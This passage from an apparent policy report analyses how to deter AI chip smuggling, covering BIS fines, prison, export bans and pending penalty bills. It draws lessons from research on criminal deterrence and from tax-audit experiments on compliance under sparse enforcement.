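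The American maximum fine largely preserves marginal deterrence, because a smuggler who ships ten times as many chips faces ten times the fine. But this deterrence fails once the fine exceeds what the smuggler can pay. Someone with $10 million that the authorities can collect loses the same $10 million whether BIS fines them over $5 million or $50 million worth of servers, so once they have decided to smuggle, the fine gives them no reason to keep the shipment small. Prison can restore some marginal deterrence if judges give longer sentences for larger shipments.

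### What happens when punishments change

*Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on crime by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, found much more consistent evidence that people respond to the certainty of being caught than to the severity of the punishment. It found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost. *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), by the economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary, found considerable evidence that crime responds to police numbers and the availability of decent jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to harsher sentences.

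Some of the better studies of certainty use events that moved police for reasons unrelated to ordinary crime. After a terrorist bombing in Buenos Aires in 1994, police guarded Jewish and Muslim institutions throughout the city around the clock. In *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (2004), Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky compared car thefts on guarded and unguarded blocks. Thefts fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks, but the guards had no noticeable effect one or two blocks away. In a broader study of American cities, *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* (2018), Chalfin and McCrary estimated that 10% more police leads to roughly 5% less crime, weighted by its cost to victims.

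Most studies of severity concern prison sentences. In *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied California's law that gave offenders with two serious convictions at least 25 years for a third felony. They compared people convicted of two serious offences with people tried for two but convicted of only one. Those facing the harsher sentence had 17 to 20% fewer felony arrests, a modest reduction for such a large increase in punishment. David Lee and Justin McCrary studied young offenders in Florida, who face much heavier sentences once they turn 18. Offending dropped by only about 2% at that age, which was too small a change to distinguish from chance.

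Heavier penalties seem to deter better when offenders know exactly what penalty they face. In 2006 Italy released thousands of prisoners early, on condition that anyone who reoffended within five years would serve the rest of the old sentence on top of the new one. Two people convicted of the same crime could face different penalties for their next offence, depending on when they had entered prison. Francesco Drago and colleagues found in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (2009) that each extra month of remaining sentence lowered reoffending by 1.3%.

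None of these studies varied a fine, and a fine can affect an offender sooner than the twentieth year of a prison sentence. In *The Response of Criminals and Noncriminals to Fines* (2004), Avner Bar-Ilan and Bruce Sacerdote studied drivers who ran red lights in Israel and San Francisco. Authorities in both places more than doubled the fine while cameras kept recording violations, so the researchers could measure the fine's effect without a change in policing. Violations fell sharply. A 10% higher fine was associated with roughly 2 to 3% fewer violations, and drivers with criminal records responded about as much as others did.

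Small fines can backfire. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini persuaded six of ten Israeli day-care centres to fine parents a small sum for collecting their children late. Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine, apparently because parents had come to see lateness as a service they could buy.

The red-light study is the best reason to think that heavier fines could deter some chip diversion. However, the cameras caught many of the violations at their junctions, the drivers could usually pay, and the bill came within weeks. Becker proposed combining rare detection with enormous fines, and there is little evidence about that combination because governments rarely try it. The policing studies are also an imperfect guide, because a guard on the street stops a thief on the spot, while a BIS agent at a desk deters only those who think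 an investigation will eventually reach them.

### Who paid the fines of 2024 to 2026

BIS has begun to impose much larger penalties. The total rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to *FY27 BIS Budget*, testimony by the head of the bureau (Kessler, 2026). Kessler added that by July 2026 BIS had already imposed twice as much in administrative penalties as in all of 2025. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, testimony by the enforcement chief (Peters, 2026), gives $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties for fiscal year 2025, plus more than $81 million in criminal forfeitures. The two totals are not directly comparable because Peters uses the government's fiscal year, which ended in September 2025, and separates forfeitures from penalties.

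Penalties were low in 2024, so measuring from that year exaggerates the increase. Kessler called earlier penalties "anemic", but in 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to Huawei, which is still the largest penalty BIS has imposed on its own. One or two cases can decide a year's total. The $252 million Applied Materials penalty, which BIS announced in February 2026, is almost 16 times everything it imposed in 2024. A distributor who hears of a twentyfold increase can infer that BIS now fines large companies heavily, but can infer almost nothing about the chance of getting caught.

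The large fines against Applied Materials, Cadence ($95 million) and Bosch concerned products other than AI chips. Peters also mentions a $1.5 million penalty against Exyte Management for failing to prevent transfers within China to companies on the Entity List. Kharon, a company that researches trade and sanctions risks, found that almost all of BIS's penalty cases in early 2026 involved sales to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Applied Materials, Cadence, Bosch and Exyte were all established businesses, from which a government can collect fines.

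People accused of smuggling AI chips have mostly faced criminal charges instead. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* summarises three sets of cases. In Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, prosecutors allege that a network exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. One defendant, who has pleaded guilty, received more than $50 million in transfers from China. In the second, four people allegedly used a Florida company, Janford Realtor, to obtain chips, and received nearly $4 million from China. The third involves ALX Solutions, a Californian company formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips involved. Its two operators allegedly received about $1 million from one company in China, along with other payments.

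A company like that has little to fear from a fine based on the value of its sales. It may never have held that much money at once, since smugglers spend most of what they receive on the next chips. Forfeiture of whatever is left and prison for the people involved are more serious threats.

Fines on large companies can still impede smugglers indirectly. A server maker that has read about the Applied Materials fine may look harder at a new customer in Thailand, and each supplier that does this makes it harder for smugglers to buy. The settlement also makes later violations easier to notice. According to the law firm Torres Trade Law, it requires Applied Materials to carry out audits covering 2026 and 2027 and to continue training its staff. But companies also need to know what the rules require, and *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think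 tank CSIS, finds that government training and outreach have slowed as the fines have grown.

### Prison, export bans and lost supply

Once a fine reaches the most an offender can pay, the government has to threaten something else to increase the penalty. Polinsky and Shavell argued in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (1984) that it should use fines up to that limit before adding prison. Prison is expensive for the state and takes up the prisoner's time without benefiting anyone else, whereas a fine transfers money from the offender to the state.

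Prison could deter small smugglers even if few of them get caught. Suppose four people split a gain of $1.3 million, about what $4 million of sales would bring at a 50% markup. Each gains roughly $330,000. At a 10% sanction probability, the punishment would have to seem as bad as losing $3 million to deter each of them. Many people would pay that much, if they had it, to avoid several years in prison. For one person who stands to gain $53 million, the equivalent loss is $477 million, and it is much less clear that a realistic sentence would seem that bad.

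Prison also requires an arrest, and an organiser who stays in China has little reason to fear one. The threat probably most deters the people in America who buy and ship the chips, but organisers abroad can recruit replacements as long as they can pay them enough to take the risk.

Taking away a company's export privileges doesn't require an arrest. A BIS denial order bars the target from American exports and makes it unlawful for others to deal with it in those exports. After certain convictions the ban can last ten years. BIS can also issue a temporary order before it has proved a past violation, if it needs to prevent an imminent one. It can do this without hearing the other side first, and the order lasts up to 180 days and can be renewed. A temporary order avoids much of the delay that weakens fines, because the company loses its trade immediately instead of after years of investigation.

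The threat of exclusion deters only companies with lawful business to lose, such as a server maker or a data-centre operator that regularly buys Nvidia chips. A company that BIS has already cut off has no lawful American supply left to protect, so the threat no longer gives it a reason to refuse smuggled chips. Stigler identified the same problem with cutting off a thief's hand.

The Bureau of Industry and Security now also threatens whole countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of its November rule, warns that Commerce will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. Their countries could face penalties including import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the export-control system. The foreign companies involved could face Entity List designations and temporary export bans. A government in Southeast Asia can search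 a warehouse that American agents cannot, and the threat gives it a reason to do so.

Unlike fines, such measures reduce Nvidia's sales and deprive honest data centres in the country of chips. Washington may therefore hesitate to carry out the threat, and the threat will deter less if smugglers and their governments expect that hesitation. A threat to fine a single company $100 million is more believable because it is much easier to carry out.

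### Bills to raise the maximum

Peters told Congress in February that the current financial penalties are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors", noting that violations of the separate controls on arms exports can cost about $1.2 million each. That comparison is irrelevant to a large chip deal, because the fine can reach twice the deal's value, far more than either flat amount. Legislation now before Congress would change both the flat amount and the multiple for chip violations.

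The ECRA Penalty Increase Act would raise the flat amount to $1.2 million and the multiple from two to four times the transaction value, according to the Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 44–0 in April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853* (2025). The U.S. Senate's *ECRA Penalty Increase Act*, introduced in June as *S. 4883* (2026), would make the same two changes. In September CSIS still described the legislation as pending. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

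They might attach it to the annual defence bill, which is how Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. A Senate committee reported a version of the fiscal year 2027 bill in June. The House approved its own version by 216 votes to 212 in July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*.

For the $50 million deal, the higher multiple would allow a $200 million fine. The break-even probability would fall from 53% to 27% if the smuggler keeps the gain, and from 35% to 21% if the smuggler forfeits it. This would greatly strengthen deterrence for smugglers who can pay, provided that BIS imposes the maximum. If smugglers responded to fines as drivers did at red lights, doubling the fine would reduce violations by 13 to 19%, but the two groups are so different that this is at best a rough guess.

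Another bill, proposed by two members of the House in April 2026, would raise the probability of punishment by extending the time limit for pursuing export violations from five years to ten (Office of Congressman Ryan Mackenzie, *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). Suppose that investigators have a 5% chance each year of uncovering and proving an old deal. The chance of punishment is then 23% within five years and 40% within ten. A smuggler who discounts future losses by 10% a year would treat these as about 17% and 26%, so the longer limit would still increase the expected penalty by roughly half. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because messages disappear and witnesses forget.

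## What do tax audits show about compliance under thin enforcement?

Tax agencies can audit only a small share of taxpayers, and several have run large experiments to learn what keeps the rest paying. By the end of September 2025, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had audited 0.36% of individual returns for tax years 2015 to 2023, or about one in 280, according to *IRS Audit Statistics 2026*, a law firm's summary of official data. That figure will rise a little, because the IRS can still open audits for the latest years.

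The audit rate, the share of taxpayers examined, rises steeply with income. For 2021, *Compliance presence*, a chapter of the IRS's annual data book, gives a rate of 0.9% for people reporting $1 million to $5 million, 3.9% for those reporting $5 million to $10 million, and 6.6% for those reporting more than $10 million.

The IRS usually adds a 20% penalty to the tax it recovers, so an evader who is caught pays 1.2 times the evaded tax. Evasion breaks even when the chance of getting caught is 1 ÷ 1.2, or 83%. The Allingham–Sandmo model therefore implies that nearly everyone should cheat.

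Yet most tax gets paid. For tax year 2022, the IRS (2024) projected a gross tax gap, the difference between what people and companies owe and what they pay on time, of $696 billion. *Tax Gap For 2022 Estimated At $696 Billion, IRS Says* (Bramwell, 2024) reports that the agency expected to collect $90 billion of this later. On these projections, Americans paid about 85% of their taxes voluntarily and on time, and almost 87% including later collections. This seems to be the latest projection, and NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) still used it in September.

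### A third of the auditors leave

The IRS's capacity to enforce tax law has recently become much weaker. The *Snapshot Report* (2026) from TIGTA, the agency's inspector general, counts 31,273 departures between January 2025 and January 2026. After some rehiring, the workforce was 28% smaller. About 33% of revenue agents, who audit the more complicated returns, had left. Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks* puts that loss at 3,864 people.

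The IRS had 20,098 examination and collection staff in September 2023 and 27,217 a year later, after Congress gave it extra money, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. By January 2026 it had 17,517, fewer than before the hiring began.

IRS audits fell as the agency's staff shrank. The IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal year 2025 than in 2024. Audits of people reporting more than $400,000 in income dropped from about 58,000 to 43,000, according to Taxgirl (2026). The division that covers small businesses and the self-employed opened no new audits from March to September 2025. Audit revenue fell from roughly $10 billion to $6.5 billion, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026).

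Total federal tax collections reached a record $5.3 trillion in the same year. Collections depend mainly on how much people earn, and many people filed their 2025 returns before the cuts were widely known, so the record doesn't show that the missing auditors had been useless. Evasion on later returns will show up only after the IRS has audited a sample of them, which takes years. The cuts may eventually provide evidence about deterrence, but for now the better evidence comes from experiments.

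### Income that somebody else reports

Denmark's tax agency ran the most thorough of these experiments with a group of economists (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, 2010). It sampled about 42,800 individual taxpayers. The agency audited half of them without warning, checking every item on the returns they filed in 2007, and deliberately left the other half unaudited. The audits used 21% of the agency's auditing resources for the year.

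Auditors in Denmark found that people had evaded tax on only about 1.8% of their income, even though marginal tax rates were then as high as 62% and the ordinary audit rate was 4.2%. Evasion varied greatly with how the income was reported. People failed to declare about 37% of income that only the taxpayer reports, such as profits from self-employment, but just 0.3% of income covered by third-party reporting, where an employer, bank or pension fund also sends the figures to the government.

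Third parties report about 95 of every 100 kroner of Danish income, and people hide roughly 0.3 of those 95. They declare the other 5 themselves and hide nearly 2 of them. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (NBER, 2010) found that this self-reported income accounted for 87% of the detected evasion. Danes who had the chance to cheat did so fairly freely, but most of the others had no chance to.

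Suppose a nurse earns $80,000 from a hospital and $4,000 in cash from private tutoring. The audit rate is the same whichever income the nurse underreports, but the chance of detection is very different. If the nurse leaves out the cash, the tax office will probably never know without an audit. If the nurse leaves out $4,000 of the wages, a computer will find that the return doesn't match the hospital's report.

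Kleven and colleagues adapted the standard model to this by letting the detection probability, p, rise with the amount hidden. If an evader who gets caught pays s times the evaded tax, hiding one more dollar is worthwhile for a risk-neutral taxpayer only as long as

p × s × (1 + ε) < 1

where ε is the percentage by which p rises when hidden income rises by 1%. If ε is zero, this is the simple rule from before. With the American penalty, where s is 1.2, an ε of 9 would lower the break-even probability from 83% to 1 ÷ (1.2 × 10), or about 8%. The extra dollar matters so much because it endangers everything the taxpayer has already hidden. The nurse can hide the tutoring money at little risk, but the first dollar of missing wages would draw attention to the whole return. A tax system can therefore have few audits and mild penalties and still leave most people with little to gain from evading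 more.

The American system works on the same principle. The IRS says it received almost 4.6 billion information returns from employers, banks and others in fiscal year 2024. In 2025 it closed 497,621 audits and more than three times as many automated cases. In 987,460 of the automated cases, its computers had found a mismatch between a return and a third party's report, and in another 592,773 it used such reports to work out the tax of people who hadn't filed. The mismatch cases brought in about $6,000 of additional tax each, while recommended additions averaged about $54,000 per audit, so automated matching mainly deals with small and simple discrepancies.

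American estimates of evasion follow the Danish pattern. The IRS estimated that in tax years 2014 to 2016, people misreported about 1% of income subject to both third-party reporting and withholding, and 55% of income subject to little or no third-party reporting or withholding.

### How a paper trail protects a tax

Wages differ from business profits in many ways besides who reports them, so the Danish comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the information itself. An experiment described in *No Taxation without Information* (2015) comes closer. The economist Dina Pomeranz ran it with the Chilean tax authority, and it covered more than 400,000 firms that paid value-added tax (VAT).

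Under VAT, each firm charges tax on its sales and subtracts the tax it has paid on its purchases. A restaurant that buys tables wants an invoice from the furniture maker, because the invoice lets it claim the tax back. That invoice also gives the tax authority a record of the furniture maker's sale. The final consumer lacks this incentive, since a diner has no tax to reclaim and little reason to insist on a receipt.

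The authority sent some firms, chosen at random, a letter warning of closer scrutiny. The warning had little effect on reported sales between firms and more on reported sales to consumers. This is the pattern expected if invoices between firms already deter much of the cheating that the threat of an audit would deter.

Pomeranz then looked at how the threat of an audit affects a firm's trading partners. The authority took about 5,600 small firms that it suspected of evasion and told a random half that it would audit them. The warned firms' suppliers began to pay more tax, but the firms' customers didn't. A firm expecting an audit wants proper invoices for its purchases, and the authority can use those invoices to see what its suppliers have sold.

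The records are useful only if someone can check them easily and the parties don't collude. Two firms can agree to leave a sale off both sets of books. Kleven and colleagues assume that this is difficult in large companies, where many employees see the accounts, but possible in small ones. In the mid-2010s, Uruguay's tax authority had invoices too, but they were on paper, so officials could compare them only during an audit.

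### How far the audit rate understates detection

Suppose third parties, such as employers and banks, report 95% of all income in a country. Computer matching detects 99% of the income that taxpayers hide from this category, and audits detect 4% of the other income they hide. A randomly chosen dollar of income would then have a 94% chance of being detected if hidden, even though the audit rate is only 4%.

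Evaders tend to hide the dollars that are least visible, and for those the chance of detection is still 4% or less, since an audit may miss them. A high average detection probability explains why overall compliance is high, but it is a poor guide to the risk a determined evader faces.

Annual audit rates also understate the risk because an auditor can usually go back several years. If 2% of small businesses are audited each year and each audit covers the three previous years, a given return has about a 6% chance of eventually being audited. If audits cover six years, the chance is about 11%. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2017) gives this range for self-employed Americans, using IRS figures from before the recent cuts.

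### Conscience and exaggerated fear

In Denmark, people declared about 63% of the income that only they knew about, as far as the auditors could tell. Third-party reporting can't explain why they declared any of it. Many economists have attributed such compliance to tax morale, a sense that paying is right or that respectable people do it.

The best evidence for tax morale comes from places with no enforcement. For *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (2016), Nadja Dwenger and colleagues studied a local Protestant church tax in Germany. The church had never checked or punished anyone. About a fifth of the people who owed the tax still paid it in full, but most paid less than they owed.

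Appeals to conscience have mostly failed to raise compliance. In the 1990s, Minnesota's tax authority tested two letters to taxpayers, one about the value of public services and one about the honesty of their fellow citizens, and neither had a clear effect. Michael Hallsworth and colleagues had more success in *The Behavioralist as Tax Collector* (2017), in which British taxpayers with overdue bills paid sooner after reading that most people pay on time, though these taxpayers had already declared what they owed.

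Bérgolo and colleagues directly compared appeals to conscience with warnings of punishment. In August 2015 Uruguay's tax authority sent certified letters to small and medium-sized firms, choosing at random which version each firm received. Some firms got only general information about the authority. Others got the same letter with an added paragraph, either on their chance of an audit and the penalty for evasion, or on the schools, police cars and doctors' hours that the country could afford if tax evasion fell by 10%. Because every firm received a letter, the comparison excludes the effect of simply hearing from the tax office.

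Over the next twelve months, firms sent the letter about audits paid 6.3% more VAT than those sent the general letter. They also paid more of other taxes, so they hadn't shifted their evasion to those taxes. Their payments for earlier periods rose by 38%, which suggests that some owners corrected old returns. The letter about public services raised VAT payments by 4.3%, but this estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and payments of other taxes hardly changed.

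If firms in Uruguay had been evading 26% of the VAT they owed, as an outside estimate suggests, a 6.3% increase in payments would remove about 18% of the evasion (0.063 × 74 ÷ 26). Bérgolo and colleagues get 24% by dividing 6.3 by 26, but that treats the increase as a share of tax owed when it is a share of tax paid. Either would be a large reduction from adding a paragraph to a letter.

Part of the explanation may be that people overestimate the risk of an audit. In a survey of the firms nine months later, those that had read nothing about audits put the chance of one in the next three years at 40.7% on average, when the true figure was 11.7%. Their average estimate of the penalty was almost exactly right. The survey was small, with 137 firms in that group, and a third of them answered exactly 50%, which can be a way of saying "I don't know". Excluding those answers, the average estimate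 of the audit risk was still 31.5%.

Owners' overestimates of the chance of an audit cannot fully explain their compliance either. The average penalty in Uruguay was about 31% on top of the tax, so evasion was worthwhile for a risk-neutral owner unless the chance of being caught exceeded 1 ÷ 1.31, or 76%. An owner who believed the chance of an audit was 41% should still have evaded as much as possible. The letter about audits also lowered owners' estimates of that chance to 35.2% but led them to pay more tax, the opposite of what the standard model predicts.

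Bérgolo and colleagues conclude that firms respond emotionally to the thought of an audit and pay little attention to the odds. A simpler possibility is that owners took the letter as a sign that the tax authority was watching them. The letter said that the authority had picked them at random, but some owners may not have believed it.

### Threatening a particular taxpayer

The Uruguayan letters gave statistics, but other experiments have told people that the authority would examine their own returns. *Taxpayer Response to an Increased Probability of Audit* (2001), by Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian, reports the earliest large one, which took place in Minnesota. In 1995, a random group of 1,724 taxpayers learned by letter that the state would "closely examine" the returns they were about to file.

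People with low and middle incomes responded by reporting more tax than a control group, relative to the year before. Nearly all of the response came from those with income from a business or farm. For people without such income, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, as one would expect when third parties report people's income.

High-income taxpayers who received the warning reported less income than those who did not. Slemrod and colleagues suggest that the wealthy and their advisers treat an audit as a negotiation. An adviser who expects the auditor to challenge some deductions has a reason to claim more at the start, to have something to concede. Kleven and colleagues note that the difference was not statistically significant, so it may have been chance. But the result does not support the idea that a warning works best on people with the most money at stake.

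The Danish agency also sent warnings in the spring after its surprise audits. Employees had just received tax returns pre-filled with the third-party figures, which they could correct until May. The agency told a third of them that they would certainly be audited, told another third that half of their group would be, and told the rest nothing. Employees who got a warning were more likely to raise their reported income, and the warning of a certain audit had a stronger effect than the warning of a 50% chance.

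Danish employees report little income themselves, so the letters could not change much. For administrative reasons, the agency could not include the self-employed, who had far more income they could hide. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to the probability of an audit, but it is a poor guide to how much the people most likely to evade would respond.

The effect of warning letters also fades. In Uruguay, the effect on VAT was less than half as large in the second year as in the first and was no longer statistically significant. In Chile, it had almost vanished by the eighteenth month. Owners presumably forgot the letter or noticed that no auditor had come.

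### What an audit changes afterwards

Actual audits have a longer effect. Researchers measure it using audits that tax agencies conduct at random to estimate how much evasion there is. In other audits, agencies choose returns that look suspicious, so comparing those taxpayers with everyone else wouldn't isolate the audit's effect.

*Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (2018), by Jason DeBacker and colleagues, used the IRS's random audits for tax years 2006 to 2009 and found that taxpayers reported more income in the years after an audit. The response was stronger among people whose income was harder for third parties to report.

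*The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Arun Advani, William Elming and Jonathan Shaw, 2023) covers more than 53,000 random audits of people in Britain who file their own tax returns. About one in three had underpaid. Reported tax rose after an audit and stayed higher for at least five years. This extra tax came to roughly 1.5 times what the audits themselves recovered, so an authority that counts only the money recovered in audits misses about 60% of the revenue they bring in.

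It is less clear that fear caused this increase. Kleven and colleagues found a similar increase in Denmark the year after the surprise audits, and think that an audit makes people raise their estimate of the risk of detection. If so, honest taxpayers who were audited should also become more careful. In Britain, only those found to have made errors changed what they reported. The effect also lasted longest for steady income, such as pensions, and faded faster for income that varies from year to year.

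Advani and colleagues attribute both results to what the tax authority learns from an audit. Once an auditor has found that someone earns £15,000 in rent, a return showing £3,000 the next year will look odd. The taxpayer has to keep reporting honestly for as long as the old figure remains a good guide to the new one. On this account, an audit works partly like third-party reporting, because it gives officials a figure to compare with the next return. A warning letter doesn't, which may be why its effect is so much shorter.

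The most detailed accounting of audit costs and revenue is *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (2023), by William Boning, Nathaniel Hendren, Ben Sprung-Keyser and Ellen Stuart. Using IRS records, it found that each dollar spent auditing individuals for tax years 2010 to 2014 initially raised $2.17. Audits of the richest 0.1% cost more but initially raised $6.30 per dollar spent.

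They then used random audits to estimate the later payments, which came to at least three times the initial revenue. That ratio is twice the British one, and the two countries audit different people in different ways, so I would not rely heavily on either figure. With the later payments included, a dollar spent on additional audits of the top tenth of earners returned more than $12, and a dollar spent on the bottom half returned about $5.

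Between those tax years the IRS cut its audits by 40%, which let the researchers estimate the value of the lowest-priority audits. These had brought in about as much revenue as the average audit and cost less. Adding more audits therefore doesn't seem to quickly lead the IRS to audit mostly honest taxpayers. If the audits that the IRS didn't do in fiscal year 2025 would have had the same later effects, the government could eventually lose about $10 billion on top of the $3.5 billion drop in audit revenue.

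### How far the effect spreads

These returns leave out general deterrence, which is much harder to measure because researchers have to know who might have heard about someone else's audit.

*Heard It Through the Grapevine* (William Boning, John Guyton and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on firms that seemed at risk of not handing over the tax they had withheld from their employees' pay. The IRS randomly chose which firms to visit, which to send a letter and which to leave alone. Visited firms paid substantially more tax. Other clients of their tax preparers also paid slightly more, presumably because the preparers had passed on the news or become more careful. Letters had a much smaller effect on the firms that received them and no detectable effect on other firms.

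However, subsidiaries of the visited firms paid slightly less, perhaps because their parent companies delayed other payments to pay the IRS.

Neighbours may talk about enforcement more than businesses do. In *Enforcement Spillovers* (2011), Johannes Rincke and Christian Traxler studied Austrian households that hadn't registered for the television licence fee. Snowfall kept door-to-door inspectors away from some villages, so inspections varied for a reason unrelated to evasion. For about every three households that the inspectors caught, one more in the area registered unprompted. Tax audits are normally confidential, though, so neighbours are less likely to notice one than a doorstep inspection in a village.

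### Audits that reassure or miss the evader

Taxpayers may report less income after an audit that finds nothing. In *Do Audits Deter Future Noncompliance?* (2020), Sebastian Beer and colleagues followed about 7,500 self-employed Americans. Those whom the IRS charged additional tax reported 64% more taxable income the next year than they otherwise would have, while those it cleared reported about 15% less. Some of the cleared taxpayers may have underreported income without being caught and concluded that auditors don't find much. Others may have been overpaying out of caution.

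These were ordinary audits, not random ones, which makes the 15% less certain. The IRS may have picked some people because they had an unusual year, and their income could have fallen afterwards even without an audit. The British random audits showed no such drop among people with correct returns. But *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (DeBacker et al., 2015) found a related pattern among American corporations, which became gradually more aggressive in reducing their tax for a few years after an audit, then pulled back sharply. They may have thought that the IRS wouldn't audit them again soon.

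A more serious problem is that auditors can examine a return thoroughly and still miss evasion. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton et al., 2021) compared random audits with other IRS data and found that the audits had missed most evasion through offshore accounts and through businesses whose profits are reported on their owners' personal returns. After correcting for this, the paper estimated that the top 1% fail to report more than 20% of their true income, compared with 7% for the bottom half. Sophisticated evasion that random audits don't detect accounted for about 6 percentage points of the top 1% figure.

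They explain the pattern by the cost of concealment. Suppose an evader can pay $50,000 for an arrangement that cuts the chance of detection to 1%. Someone hiding $1 million of tax, who would owe $1.2 million if caught, faces an expected payment of $84,000 at a 7% detection probability and $12,000 with the arrangement. The $72,000 saving exceeds the $50,000 price, so the arrangement is worth buying. Someone hiding $100,000 would save only $7,200 and wouldn't buy it.

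If the detection probability without the arrangement had been 3%, even the larger evader would have saved only $24,000 by using it and would have done without it. Raising that probability from 3% to 7% therefore leads the larger evader to adopt the arrangement, which lowers the actual risk of detection to 1%. Whether this happens in practice depends on how much concealment costs and how well auditors can detect evasion despite it, but the example gives a reason to doubt that more audits of the same kind always catch more evasion.

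The IRS bases its tax gap estimates largely on random audits and scales up the results to account for evasion that auditors miss. Kleven and colleagues describe one of its older multipliers, 3.28, as large and very uncertain. The estimate that Americans pay 85% of their taxes therefore depends partly on a guess about how much evasion goes undetected.

### The response to a higher audit rate

Economists first tried to measure how audits affect compliance by comparing places. Jeffrey Dubin, Michael Graetz and Louis Wilde compared American states in *The Effect of Audit Rates on the Federal Individual Income Tax, 1977–1986* (1990), which covers a decade when audits became much rarer. They concluded that the decline had cost the government a great deal of revenue, mostly from people it would never have audited. But tax agencies send more auditors where they suspect more evasion, which makes it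 hard to tell cause from effect, and Kleven and colleagues doubt that any study of this type has solved the problem. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem and usually find that people comply more when audits are more likely. However, the effect is small at realistic audit rates, and most participants are students playing for a few dollars.

The Uruguayan experiment measures this more directly. Bérgolo and colleagues calculated the audit probability in each letter from a random sample of 50 similar firms, so comparable owners read different but truthful figures, from 2% to 25%. A separate group of firms, which the tax authority considered high-risk, learned that they had either a 25% or a 50% chance of being audited the following year. The table converts the estimates into the change in VAT paid over the next twelve months.

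| Change in what firms read | Estimated change in VAT paid |
|---|---|
| From a general letter to one with audit statistics | 6.3% more |
| Stated audit probability 10 percentage points higher | 0.3% more, with a 90% confidence interval reaching about 4% |
| Stated audit probability of 50% instead of 25% (high-risk firms) | About 10% more, barely distinguishable from zero |

Letters that mentioned audits clearly increased the tax firms paid, but the audit probability they stated made almost no difference. Firms told the probability was 5% or less paid 8.8% more than firms that received the general letter, and firms told it was 19% or more paid 5.6% more.

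The high-risk firms' response looks more like ordinary deterrence, but the estimate is unreliable. Before the letters went out, the firms assigned the 50% letter had been paying about 8% less than the others, a gap almost as large as the later effect and in the opposite direction. Some of the apparent response may just be those firms returning to normal.

Owners may also not have taken the numbers at face value. In the survey, their beliefs were only 0.4 points higher for each additional percentage point in the letter, and that estimate was imprecise. A 10-point difference between letters was perhaps a 4-point difference in what owners believed, so firms may respond more to real changes in risk than the table suggests. At the top of the confidence interval, VAT would rise by about 1% for each point increase in what owners believed. Bérgolo and colleagues tested for this and found that, even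 allowing for owners learning little from the letters, firms responded less than the standard model predicts.

The main evidence that the probability itself matters comes from Denmark, where employees responded more to a certain audit than to a 50% chance of one. The two findings are compatible if people distinguish between "certain" and "maybe" but not between 5% and 20%. Compliance would then rise steeply when enforcement first becomes noticeable, change only a little over a long range of higher audit rates, and perhaps rise again as an audit becomes nearly unavoidable. Nobody has tested the whole range in one place, so this pattern is a guess based on separate findings.

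None of these experiments has raised the audit rate for everyone and kept it there. A private letter can't produce the gossip, professional advice and personal experience that would follow if audits actually became twice as common, and a firm that reads about a 20% risk may relax when the year passes without a visit. A lasting increase could therefore affect compliance more than the letters did. But it would also give wealthy evaders more reason to pay for concealment, and the extra revenue would depend heavily on whether the new auditors could find evasion that earlier audits had missed.

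## Do the tax findings carry over to chip smuggling?

Tax agencies achieve high compliance with few audits mainly because employers, banks and trading partners keep records that the taxpayer can't control. Chip sales leave such records too. Nvidia knows how many chips it sold to a server maker, the server maker knows which distributor took the machines, and a freight company knows where it delivered them. But these companies have less reason to correct a false entry. An employer deducts wages from its own taxable profit, so it gains nothing by understating them. A chip supplier and its customer both profit from a sale, and neither gains by telling officials that the real user is someone else. Most of these records also stay in company files until an investigator asks for them.

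Comparing two sets of records can still reveal missing chips. Bloomberg reporters, quoted by Epoch AI, found that the data-centre firm Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The gap doesn't prove diversion, since chips can sit in storage or in an unlisted building. Tax offices use computers to check for mismatches like this every day, whereas the public learned of this one from journalists.

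Chip offences are also larger than most tax offences, and they vary much more in size. IRS auditors recommend, on average, additional tax equal to about a quarter of the price of one eight-chip server. Epoch AI's list of reported diversions, most of them unproven, runs from six chips in a college student's case to about 80,000 in the case against people linked to Super Micro Computer. That case and the 50,000 chips apparently missing at Megaspeed account for more than four-fifths of the chips on the list. A tax agency can do well even though millions of people cheat a little. But if one chip distributor in a hundred diverts 50,000 chips, the compliance of the other 99 hardly matters, so a high compliance rate is a poor guide to whether the controls work.

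Very large orders attract attention. One broker's $120 million order was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the customer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted. If that is right, the inspection missed the diversion, like the tax audits that miss offshore accounts.

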